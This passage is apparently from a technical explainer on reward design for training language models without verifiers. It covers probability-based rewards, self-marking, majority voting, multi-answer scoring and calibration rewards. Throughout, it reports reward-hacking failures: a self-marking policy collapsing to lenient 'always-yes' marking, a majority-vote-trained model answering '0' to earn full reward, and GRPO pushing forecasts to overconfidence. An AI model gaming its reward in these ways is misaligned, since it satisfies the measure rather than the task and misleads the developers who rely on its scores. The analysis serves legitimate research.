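where the indicator **1** is 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. Every term in the sum vanishes except the one for the reference answer, which leaves VeriFree's reward. The two rewards therefore push the policy towards the same goal.

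VeriFree's push is steadier, however. Like Su and colleagues' soft rewards, it replaces a random draw with its average, but here the draw is the policy's answer instead of the verifier's verdict. Let $G_{\text{match}}$ be the training update (the gradient) from one sampled answer under exact matching, and $G_{\text{free}}$ the update under VeriFree. Averaging $G_{\text{match}}$ over all the answers that could follow the same reasoning gives $G_{\text{free}}$, so the law of total variance says that

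$$\text{Var}(G_{\text{match}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{Var}(G_{\text{match}} \mid z)\big] + \text{Var}(G_{\text{free}})$$

The first term on the right is the variation from sampling the answer. It cannot be negative, so VeriFree's update never varies more than the update that samples an answer. Both updates still vary with the sampled reasoning.

VeriFree's update has two parts. The first makes the reasoning more likely if it gave the reference answer a higher probability than the other attempts did. The second makes the reference answer more likely after that reasoning, in proportion to the probability it already had, so reasoning that points to a different answer adds little to this part.

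### When one string stands for many

The proof fails if more than one string is correct. Suppose the reference answer to the question about ethanol is "acetaldehyde", and after sound reasoning the policy assigns probability 0.5 to "acetaldehyde", 0.3 to "ethanal" and 0.2 to wrong answers. The probability of a correct answer is 0.8, but VeriFree gives a reward of only 0.5. The policy can raise its reward to 0.8 without learning any chemistry, by shifting the probability of "ethanal" to "acetaldehyde". Sound reasoning that uses systematic names throughout, and so leads to "ethanal" with probability 0.9, would receive at most 0.1. Muddled reasoning would receive more if it left the policy unsure of the answer but gave "acetaldehyde" a probability above 0.1.

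Zhou and colleagues give an example of such a mismatch. One training question asks which objects' distances astronomers measure using the period-luminosity relation. The trained policy outputs "Cepheid variables", but the reference answer is "cepheid variable stars".

The exact remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the right answers, which would give 0.8 in the ethanol example. Zhou and colleagues tried adding equivalent answers in mathematics. They had a stronger model answer 12,000 problems, kept the answers that a rule-based verifier accepted, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on the enlarged set. Scores on four tests improved only slightly. This is weak evidence for other subjects, because rules can already recognise the added answers, such as 1.6 for 8/5, while no program can list all the ways to word a legal conclusion.

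The main experiment used about 61,000 of Ma and colleagues' questions, those left after removing poor questions and keeping only reference answers of fewer than seven tokens. The length limit would exclude the question about the one-dollar coat, whose answer is "Probably yes, as an exception to the usual rule". The comparison runs used Ma and colleagues' verifier model.

| Policy | Reward | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond | Law part of MMLU-Pro |
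|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Verifier model | 47.0% | 24.5% | 36.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | VeriFree | 46.9% | 24.8% | 30.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Verifier model | 63.0% | 34.3% | 44.4% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriFree | 63.5% | 35.1% | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Verifier model | 65.9% | 37.1% | 43.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriFree | 67.2% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 37.3% |

VeriFree does about as well as the verifier model, and slightly better in law at every size. But the runs with the verifier model also used Ma and colleagues' penalty for answers of the wrong length, so the verifier is not the only difference. All these tests are also multiple choice, so they cannot measure whether the policy has learned to avoid correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

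### Averaging the tokens

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a single unlikely token can reduce a reward based on it to almost zero. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean of the token probabilities instead.

| Ten-token reference answer | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens at 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Nine tokens at 0.8 and one at 0.01 | 0.0013 | 0.72 |

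The policy might have used a synonym in place of the odd token. That token cuts the product by a factor of 80 and the mean by a tenth.

The mean is no longer the probability of writing the reference answer, so it loses the link with exact matching. It also gives a decisive word no more weight than any other. Suppose the reference answer is "the shop must sell", with one token per word. One attempt reaches the right conclusion but would word it differently, and after it the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.95. Another attempt concludes that "the shop must not sell", and the probabilities are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. The products are 0.14 and 0.04, which rank the right conclusion higher, but the means are 0.64 and 0.73, which rank the wrong one higher.

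Yu and colleagues also subtract the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. The subtraction alone would have no effect under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean and so cancels any amount taken equally from every attempt at a question. The effect must come from the cut-off at zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that is worse than none. They also skip questions whose rewards barely vary, which stops GRPO from magnifying tiny differences.

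Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from Ma and colleagues' collection. Across seven benchmarks, RLPR averaged 53.6%, against 52.6% for a rule-based verifier, 52.0% for Ma and colleagues' model and 49.4% for their own run of VeriFree. RLPR's lead over the rule-based verifier was one point with Qwen and 3.8 points with a Llama policy.

The averaging mattered far more than the other changes. On TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, the full method scored 55.4%. It scored 52.7% without the subtraction and 52.5% without the skipping. Replacing the mean with the product lowered the score to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. Yu and colleagues attribute this drop to longer reference answers, which are more likely to contain an improbable token. However, when Zhou and colleagues trained VeriFree on data that included longer answers,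 its MMLU-Pro score barely changed, at 63.2% against 63.5%. The product may therefore be less sensitive to answer length in VeriFree's setup, which also trains the policy directly on the reference answer.

Yu and colleagues also compared the rewards with human judgement. They sampled eight responses to each question, had people mark them, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematics questions that had both right and wrong responses. They computed the AUC, the chance that a right response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. On general questions, rules scored 0.61, Ma and colleagues' verifier scored 0.69 and, by Gupta and Joshi's account, RLPR's reward scored about 0.90. On mathematics questions, rules scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92, and RLPR's reward again scored higher than both.

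Ties explain much of the rules' low AUC. A rule that accepted 22% of right answers and no wrong ones would score 0.61, and Ma and colleagues found that rules accepted about that share. GRPO needs only a good ranking within each group, so AUC is a sensible measure. But the responses came from a ready-made model, so the test could not measure how accurate the ranking remains after a policy trains against the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite later work in which probability rewards still gave too little credit to correct paraphrases.

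### Long reference answers

A proof may have hundreds of tokens, and 200 tokens at 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use the logarithm of the probability, which in this case is about −45. Their method, JEPO, combines this reward with a supervised part that trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning:

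$$\underbrace{\log \pi(a^* \mid q, z)}_{\text{reward for the reasoning}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\beta \,\nabla \log \pi(a^* \mid q, z)}_{\text{supervised update}}$$

Here β sets the weight of the supervised part. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so the policy can learn from answers it would almost never produce in full. The method is named after Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average. Raising the average of the logarithms therefore raises a lower bound on the true target, the logarithm of the average. A version with a tighter bound averages the probabilities over the group before taking the logarithm.

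Tang and colleagues tested JEPO on three kinds of data with Llama 3.1 models. On MATH, where a program can check the answers, the tighter version did about as well as ordinary RLVR on test problems. In a harder set, at least 40% of the training examples had answers that the program could not check. JEPO improved more slowly than RLVR there when the program marked the answers, but scored slightly higher once a language model re-marked those the program had rejected. On the third set, which consisted of proofs, JEPO raised the probability of unseen reference proofs more than ordinary supervised training did, but nobody marked the proofs that the policy wrote. A policy could assign a high probability to reference proofs and still write invalid ones, and a valid proof by another route would earn very little reward.

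JEPO's supervised part is risky when answers are short. When Zhou and colleagues ran JEPO on their general questions, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing and the policy ended up worse than before training. They note that JEPO trains the policy to write "6" even after reasoning that arrives at 7. But they describe the supervised part at full weight, while Tang and colleagues recommend a weight (β) of 0.01 or less for short answers and about 1 for long ones. The setting may therefore explain part of the failure. On clean mathematics data, JEPO came closer to VeriFree, scoring 83.0% on MATH-500 against VeriFree's 84.6%.

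### A policy that marks its own work

Many requests have no reference answer. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, give the example of writing exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". They used DeepSeek-R1 to turn each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, and rewarded each response for the items it met. In Soft-SVeRL, the policy answers the checklist questions about its own responses.

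Without safeguards, this made the policy worse. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. The same network writes and marks the responses, so training can raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the marking more lenient. Dash and colleagues call the result "always-yes collapse". VeriFree also uses the policy to score itself, but there the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to 1, so making the reference answer more likely makes the others less likely. When the policy marks its own responses, there is no similar limit on how often it can mark them as correct.

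Dash and colleagues added three safeguards. They trained the policy to mark responses, using examples with known verdicts and its own recent responses, took several votes on each checklist item, and penalised "yes" votes on responses that had failed overall. With eight votes per item, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps.

Separate verifiers worked much better, with scores of 84.2% for a 20-billion-parameter model and 85.0% for a 120-billion-parameter one, though these came after 500 steps. Using a frozen copy of the starting policy as the verifier for 200 steps left the score at 73.8%. Freezing the verifier seems to prevent the collapse, but a verifier no better than the policy provides little useful training signal. Soft-SVeRL avoids running a second model, but it still needs outside supervision in the form of examples with known verdicts.

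### Votes as reference answers

Majority-vote rewards need neither a reference answer nor a checklist. In the basic method, described in *TTRL* (2025), the policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the reference, and each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This trains the policy to give its most common answer more often.

A program must normalise free-text answers before it can count the votes. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) groups answers by their extracted final result before counting, which is simple for numbers. But if the policy answers the ethanol question eight times, and five answers are right but use three different names, a program that doesn't normalise the names will split those five votes three ways.

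| Sampled answer | Votes | Advantage, counting strings | Advantage, counting molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ethanoic acid | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| ethanal | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| acetaldehyde | 2 | −0.77 | +0.77 |
| CH3CHO | 1 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

A poor normaliser leaves some right answers unrewarded even when the reference answer is stored. When no reference is stored, it also leads to a wrong reference, so GRPO reinforces the mistake and penalises every right answer.

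The early gains can be large. Gupta and Joshi report that *TTRL* raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, by training on the test questions without their answers. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the policy gives the wrong answer "ethene" twice and six other wrong answers once each. "Ethene" becomes the reference, yet the six other answers still correctly receive zero reward. The 92% is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because only the two "ethene" answers have a positive advantage.

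*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such a mistake grows. Training rewards a popular wrong answer, so the policy gives it more often and the next vote favours it by a larger margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1, whether or not it is right. This does the most harm on questions where the policy's usual answer is wrong. If most attempts at the coat question apply only the general rule, the vote makes "no" the reference answer, and training teaches the policy to stop applying the exception.

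Longer training can make the policy ignore the questions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions in this way. By step 846, the model was answering "0" to unrelated questions and earning the full reward, because all its attempts agreed. In one case, it correctly calculated that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave "0" as the final answer. When every answer earns the same reward, the policy gets no signal to correct this behaviour.

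Other runs follow the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run they cite, the accuracy of sampled answers dropped from 44.0% to 2.4%. The damage can also begin before average accuracy falls. In a study of three models, the policies lost the right answer to 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% of new ones, although average accuracy held steady or rose.

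Small training sets seem to prevent the collapse, which may be why training on a few test questions works. Some outside checking also helps. Gupta and Joshi cite one experiment in which getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when developers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that only refine the vote can improve the policy less, because their reward still depends on the policy's own answers, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes. Researchers have not settled when majority votes are reliable enough to train on, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still describes the lack of a formal account as an obstacle.

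### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | Right answers it under-credits |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFree | A reference answer, preferably short | Those in any other wording |
| RLPR | A reference answer | Those in other wordings, though usually less severely |
| JEPO | A reference answer of any length | Those that take another route, such as a different proof |
| Soft-SVeRL | A checklist and some examples with known verdicts | Those that fail a needless or badly worded checklist item |
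| Majority vote | Several attempts per question and a good normaliser | Those that most attempts miss, or that the normaliser fails to group |

A probability reward is safer when reference answers exist, because the policy cannot change the answers it is compared with. Majority voting suits cases where there are no reference answers, the policy is usually right, and a program can group the policy's answers. Few legal questions meet the last two conditions.

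A developer who has a rule-based verifier can use a probability reward to fill its gaps. Tang and colleagues used the verifier's reward whenever it accepted at least one answer in a group, and JEPO when it accepted none. This method scored about as well as RLVR when the verifier graded the answers, and about as well as JEPO under more lenient grading. Adding the two rewards together is less dependable. When Yu and colleagues combined RLPR's reward with a rule-based one on mathematics data, the score on TheoremQA rose from 44.8% to 48.8%, but the score on Minerva, a set of technical problems, fell from 50.0% to 49.0%.

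## Rewards for questions with several defensible answers

The spare-key question needs a different reward. Better matching can't help, because "under the doormat" and "with a neighbour" are different answers and both are good.

### Four reasons why good answers differ

| Why several answers are defensible | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The question is ambiguous | Who owns the record label of a singer who has recorded for several? | A clearer question |
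| Competent people disagree | Where is the best place for a spare key? | Perhaps nothing |
| Facts are missing | What is causing this patient's fever and abdominal pain? | A blood test or a scan |
| The event lies in the future | Who will be the next prime minister? | Waiting |

The appropriate reward depends on why a question has several defensible answers. An ambiguous question has a right answer for each reading, so the policy should earn the reward for giving any one of them or all of them. When people disagree, it may be worth teaching the policy what share of them holds each view. When facts are missing or the event hasn't happened yet, only one answer will turn out to be right, and the policy should state how confident it is. The one-dollar coat example involves both disagreement among lawyers and missing facts.

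### Accepting a list of answers

The simplest remedy is to store every acceptable answer and reward a match with any of them. If the question is where to leave a spare key, GRPO then stops penalising "with a neighbour". But a policy that always outputs "under the doormat" already gets the full reward, so the reward gives it no incentive to learn the alternatives. To teach the whole range, the reward has to score a set of answers.

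Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, did this for factual questions that a model answers with a search tool. They first looked for good answers missing from existing datasets. Five search models attempted nearly 50,000 questions 16 times each, and four commercial models checked the evidence for answers that differed from the reference. Zhang and colleagues kept an answer if at least three of the four found it well supported, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of 100. This process found extra answers for 19% of all questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue, a dataset of multi-step questions. Some of these extras are the same answer at a different level of detail, such as Constantinople and a palace in Constantinople, so the share of questions with truly different answers is lower.

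The policy may list as many answers as it likes. If it lists *n* answers, *h* of them are on the accepted list, and that list has *m* entries, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2h}{n+m}$$

A reply with at least one accepted answer earns 1 − 0.4(1 − F₁), and a reply with none earns 0.1 for correct layout. The table applies this rule to the spare-key question, where the accepted answers are the doormat, a neighbour and a flowerpot.

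| Reply | F₁ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| doormat | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| doormat, neighbour | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| doormat, neighbour, flowerpot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| doormat, neighbour, flowerpot, oven | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Including the oven lowers the score, but the reply that includes it still scores higher than the cautious reply with two good answers. In general, adding an answer raises the expected F₁ whenever its chance of being on the list exceeds half the current F₁. A policy with an F₁ of 0.80 therefore raises its expected score by adding any answer with more than a 40% chance of being on the list.

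A 7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 48.4% on four benchmarks of multi-step questions, compared with 44.4% for one trained on the same questions with single reference answers. Hedging may explain part of the gain. These benchmarks store one answer per question, and when one of two equally likely answers is right, a policy averages 0.50 by picking one but scores 0.67 by listing both. The lead was similar (48.1% against 44.6%) on AmbigQA, where many questions have several stored answers.

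Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, built a dataset of that name from 14,042 questions in an existing collection and found more than half of them ambiguous. A model has to find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) describes missing readings, unsupported readings and wrong answers in AmbigQA's human-written lists, which were repaired by hand to obtain a reliable set of 100 questions. A missing reading harms training because F₁ then lowers the reward for an answer that is right under that reading.

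In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead require the policy to give exactly three different answers, and reward it for the number that are correct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. Its three answers included 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 in three separate samples from a policy trained to give one answer, and it used 43% fewer tokens. However, its first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the single-answer policy. The reward ignores the order of the answers, so training does little to make the policy put its best answer first. The reward also doesn't penalise a wrong third answer, which suits a doctor's list of conditions to rule out better than a list of hiding places.

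### Why matching one person at a time produces one answer

A list gives the flowerpot the same standing as the doormat, even if far fewer people would choose it. Suppose that in a survey 60% of people say "under the doormat", 30% "with a neighbour" and 10% "in a flowerpot". A designer might try to preserve these proportions by drawing one respondent at random for each attempt and rewarding the policy if it gives the same answer. If $p_i$ is the share of people who give answer *i* and $a_i$ is the probability that the policy gives it, the average reward is

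$$\sum_i p_i a_i$$

A policy that answers in the same proportions as the public receives an average reward of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46, while one that always says "under the doormat" receives 0.60. The average reward is a weighted average of the shares, so no mixture of answers can beat always giving the most common one. Training therefore eliminates the neighbour and the flowerpot, although 40% of the respondents chose them, and would do so even if the doormat led by a single percentage point.

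One correction is to subtract the policy's probability of giving an answer from the reward for that answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes this method for choices among fixed options. If the policy answers "under the doormat" 90% of the time, that answer earns 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3, on average, so training makes it less common. Once the policy's proportions match the survey, every answer earns zero on average and training stops shifting them. The method requires the policy's overall probability for each answer. A program can read this directly when the policy picks from a menu, but it is hard to compute when many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

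### Scoring stated probabilities

Alternatively, the policy can write down a probability for each answer. If the reward were simply the probability it gave to the respondent's answer, claiming 100% for the doormat would again be best. The quadratic rule prevents this by charging for concentration. If the policy states probabilities *q* and the respondent gives answer *i*, the reward is

$$S(q, i) = 2q_i - \sum_j q_j^2$$

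| Stated probabilities (doormat, neighbour, flowerpot) | Reward if doormat | Reward if neighbour | Reward if flowerpot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.74 | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.46 |
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.94 | −0.37 | −0.57 | 0.40 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Full confidence earns the most when the respondent says "doormat", but the losses on the other 40% outweigh this. The true shares earn the highest average, because the average reward can be rewritten as

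$$\sum_i p_i\,S(q,i) = \sum_j p_j^2 - \sum_j (q_j - p_j)^2$$

The policy cannot change the first term, which depends only on the survey. The second term is the squared distance between the stated and true probabilities. It is zero only when they are equal, so exaggerating and understating both reduce the expected reward. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The rule needs only one respondent per question, so the designer never has to know the shares. The policy can also give the same reply every time without losing the minority answers, because the reply contains all three answers.

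Most researchers use an equivalent form called the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and on yes-or-no questions a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer is also a proper score, but its penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Programmers usually set a floor, and *AlphaBet* (2026) notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper.

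Even when the possible answers have an order, the Brier score ignores how far off a wrong answer was. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), in which a model predicts how much faster a program will run, also tests a score that gives credit for being close. The reward that Kang and colleagues use for prison terms gives this kind of credit too.

### Are disagreements noise or information?

Few datasets record enough opinions to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced one that does, ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements on each of 4,645 examples. Most of the examples ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The best models of the time were almost always right on examples where people agreed, but barely better than chance where people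 disagreed.

*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the recorded share of annotators who chose each label as the training target. A 7-billion-parameter policy writes a probability for each label, and the reward rises as these probabilities approach the annotators' shares. The table gives the results on ChaosNLI, where a distance of 0 would mean an exact match.

| Training | Distance from human shares | Accuracy on the majority label |
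|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Reward for matching the shares | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| The same, with extra weight on disputed examples | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Rewarding the majority label made the policy more accurate but moved its answers further from the distribution of people's opinions. A reward based on the share of annotators who chose each label improved accuracy and reduced that distance. The benefit was smaller on emotional speech, where the distance fell from 0.580 to 0.544, perhaps because each clip had only 5 to 12 annotations.

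The improvement from the extra weight in the last row is puzzling, because the weight multiplies every reward for a question by the same number, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that number almost completely. The exception is unanimous examples, where the weight is zero and removes the training signal. The improvement may come from skipping those examples or from chance.

Developers usually treat disagreement between annotators as noise, according to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), and remove it by majority vote or by asking experts. There is a good argument for doing so when a question has a right answer. Annotators misread questions and click carelessly, so if 30% of them get the answer wrong, that share is an error rate, and a policy that reproduced their answers would be learning their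 mistakes.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reviews a growing literature that takes the opposing view, that a single majority label discards meaningful information. Ni and colleagues cite studies that attribute most disagreement to ambiguity and context rather than carelessness. People from different backgrounds may read the same post as a joke or as an insult, and a majority vote always discards the minority's reading.

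Purely random mistakes can't be predicted, so trying to predict disagreement is a partial test of whether it contains information. Ni and colleagues trained small language models on the share of annotators who chose each label, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on new examples. For hate speech, the better model reached a correlation of 0.55. For ratings of how helpful a chatbot's answer was, it reached only 0.02, though a large prompted model reached 0.23. Disagreement about hate speech therefore contains a good deal of information, while disagreement about helpfulness is mostly noise or depends on things the text does not show. This supports deciding how to treat disagreement separately for each dataset.

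Majority voting also needs more annotators than most projects use. If 60% of the public hold a view, a majority of five randomly chosen people will hold the opposite view 32% of the time.

Ordinary RLVR may make models worse at predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with conventional chat models of the same size in 50 settings. On the examples that divided annotators most, the reasoning models more accurately predicted the share of annotators who chose each answer in only 18% of settings. They tended to answer as if everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. However, most of the reasoning models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

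### Confidence in a single answer

The share of people who give an answer is not the same as the chance that it is right. Ni and colleagues give the example of a label that 60% of annotators chose. If the dataset stores that label as correct, a model that predicts it with 100% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, even though its answer gives no sign that 40% of annotators chose differently.

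When facts are missing, calibrated confidence is what the reader needs. A binary reward gives no reason to provide it, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge and a confident mistake costs no more than a hesitant one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the policy state a confidence *q* after its answer and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With *y* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

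$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

If an answer has probability *p* of being right, stating a confidence of *p* maximises the average reward, which is then *p*². This grows with *p*, so the policy does best by giving the likeliest answer and stating its actual probability of being right.

The spare key example shows that both parts of the reward matter when a randomly drawn respondent decides which answer is right. The table compares RLCR with the penalty alone and with a version that uses the logarithmic score.

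| Answer and honest confidence | RLCR | Brier penalty alone | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| doormat, 60% | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| neighbour, 30% | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| oven, 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the only training signal is a penalty for miscalibrated confidence, the policy does best by giving an absurd answer and reporting almost no confidence in it. Adding a reward for correctness does not fix this if the penalty is logarithmic, because the penalty for honest uncertainty about a plausible answer can outweigh the reward for being right. Damani and colleagues prove that absurd answers are no longer the best strategy when the scoring rule is bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough, as in RLCR.

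They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer them. The model's accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary RLVR. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was 0.03, against 0.37 with RLVR. The RLVR model's calibration error equals its error rate, as we would expect from a model that always claims near certainty.

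Much of the improvement is also possible without changing the reward. A second model, trained to predict when the RLVR model was right, had a calibration error of 0.07. On six other datasets its error was 0.24 and RLCR's was 0.21, which is still large. RLCR needs only one model, and it separated right answers from wrong ones better on those datasets. But Damani and colleagues found that it could still express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question.

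Making the policy consider alternatives reduces calibration error. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) required the policy to list the possible answers, including "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. The policy received a reward of −1 if they didn't. On open-ended questions, a 4-billion-parameter model's calibration error was 0.093 after this training, compared with 0.254 with a single stated confidence, and its accuracy was almost the same.

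The "None of the above" option matters. Puri and colleagues also trained a version that gave a confidence for each of its three answers. On hard trivia questions, the three confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30% of the sets of answers contained the right one. The calibration error for its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for RLCR with a single answer.

### How GRPO can spoil an honest score

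A proper scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts only if training follows the average reward, and GRPO does not follow it because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the policy samples two forecasts, 80% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the higher forecast scores 0.03 better if the event happens and 0.17 worse if it does not. On average it scores 0.01 worse, as it should.

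In a group of two, however, the division turns any difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The higher forecast gets +1 in 80% of cases and −1 in 20%, an average of +0.6, so training pushes the policy towards 90% and then beyond. Larger groups weaken the effect but do not remove it. The forecasts' scores are furthest apart when the unlikely outcome occurs, so the division shrinks the penalties that should discourage overconfidence.

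Bereket and Leskovec showed this with a logarithmic score in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, GRPO drove every forecast to the lowest or highest number available. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. Its calibration error was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was 67% and 68%, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the problem. Wang and colleagues left out the division for this reason, and most other work on confidence should probably do the same.

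### Questions that later events resolve

Forecasting supplies RLVR with questions whose answers are uncertain now but can be checked later. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model read news headlines from before a chosen date and stated a probability, and the reward was the negative Brier score. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some of the model's replies mixed languages or turned into gibberish.

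Their best system used a different algorithm without the division, added 100,000 automatically written questions and combined seven forecasts for each question. On 1,265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model from 2024. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate than the system, with a score of 0.151.

Yes-or-no questions also reward bad reasoning about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore had language models write open-ended questions with short answers from about 248,000 news articles. One question was who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. After filtering, 52,183 of roughly 745,000 questions remained. The policy gives an answer and a probability, and a small verifier model compares the answer with the one in the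 article.

Their reward is the RLCR formula plus an extra point for a correct answer. They found that rewarding accuracy alone damaged calibration, while the RLCR formula alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, possibly because it adds little reward for small improvements. If the policy raises its chance of being right from 5% to 10%, the average RLCR reward rises by only 0.0075, from 0.0025 to 0.01, compared with 0.0575 with the extra point. The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025.

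The main danger is that the policy sees the answer in advance. *AlphaBet* proves that honest probabilities remain optimal only if no information about the outcome leaks into the material the policy reads. Chandak and colleagues used fixed monthly archives of news, because search engines return pages that publishers have since updated, and they rewrote questions that gave away the answer. When they skipped that rewriting, training made the model's forecasts worse. *FutureWorld* (2026) uses a safer but much slower method, asking about events that have not yet happened and training once the results are known.

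A single outcome is also weak evidence of a forecast's quality, because a well-reasoned 80% forecast fails one time in five. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewarding a single outcome can teach a policy to rationalise whatever happened. Using market prices as the target would make the reward less noisy, but the policy would learn the market's biases.

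### Predicting a court and judging an argument

Some legal questions call for a forecast. "Will the court order the shop to sell the coat?" has an answer once the judge rules, so a policy can state a probability beforehand and a program can score it afterwards. Kang and colleagues use rewards of this kind, though their policy gives a single prediction without a probability. A client deciding whether to sue would find a well-calibrated 70% more useful than a plain "yes".

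A policy rewarded for predicting court decisions learns what courts do, including their mistakes and habits. It may learn that a certain kind of claimant usually wins without learning why. The data are also selective, since settled disputes produce no judgment to predict.

No later event, such as a court ruling, settles whether an argument is sound. A sound argument can lose because evidence is missing. Morris Lefkowitz won nothing for the fur coats because he could not prove their value, so a policy that argued well that the advertisement was an offer, and therefore predicted damages for the coats, would receive no reward. A weak argument can also win if the judge accepts it.

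Researchers have proposed two ways to reward soundness directly. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes having the policy translate law into a formal language and rewarding it in three tiers, based on a proof checker's verdict. The checker can establish that a conclusion follows from the rules as written, but someone still has to decide whether those rules capture the law and whether a real advertisement was "clear, definite, and explicit". *Unilaw-R1* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning is consistent, the conclusion is legally valid and the cited provisions match the official texts. A program could check the citations, but two competent lawyers could give the same argument different marks for legal validity in a close case.

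## Rubrics that give partial credit

Two lawyers who disagree about whether an argument is sound can still agree about most of its parts, such as whether it states the general rule, applies the exception or cites a case that does not exist. A rubric lists such parts as criteria and gives each one a weight. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is a weighted sum of those verdicts. Ordinary RLVR is a rubric with a single criterion, "matches the reference answer".

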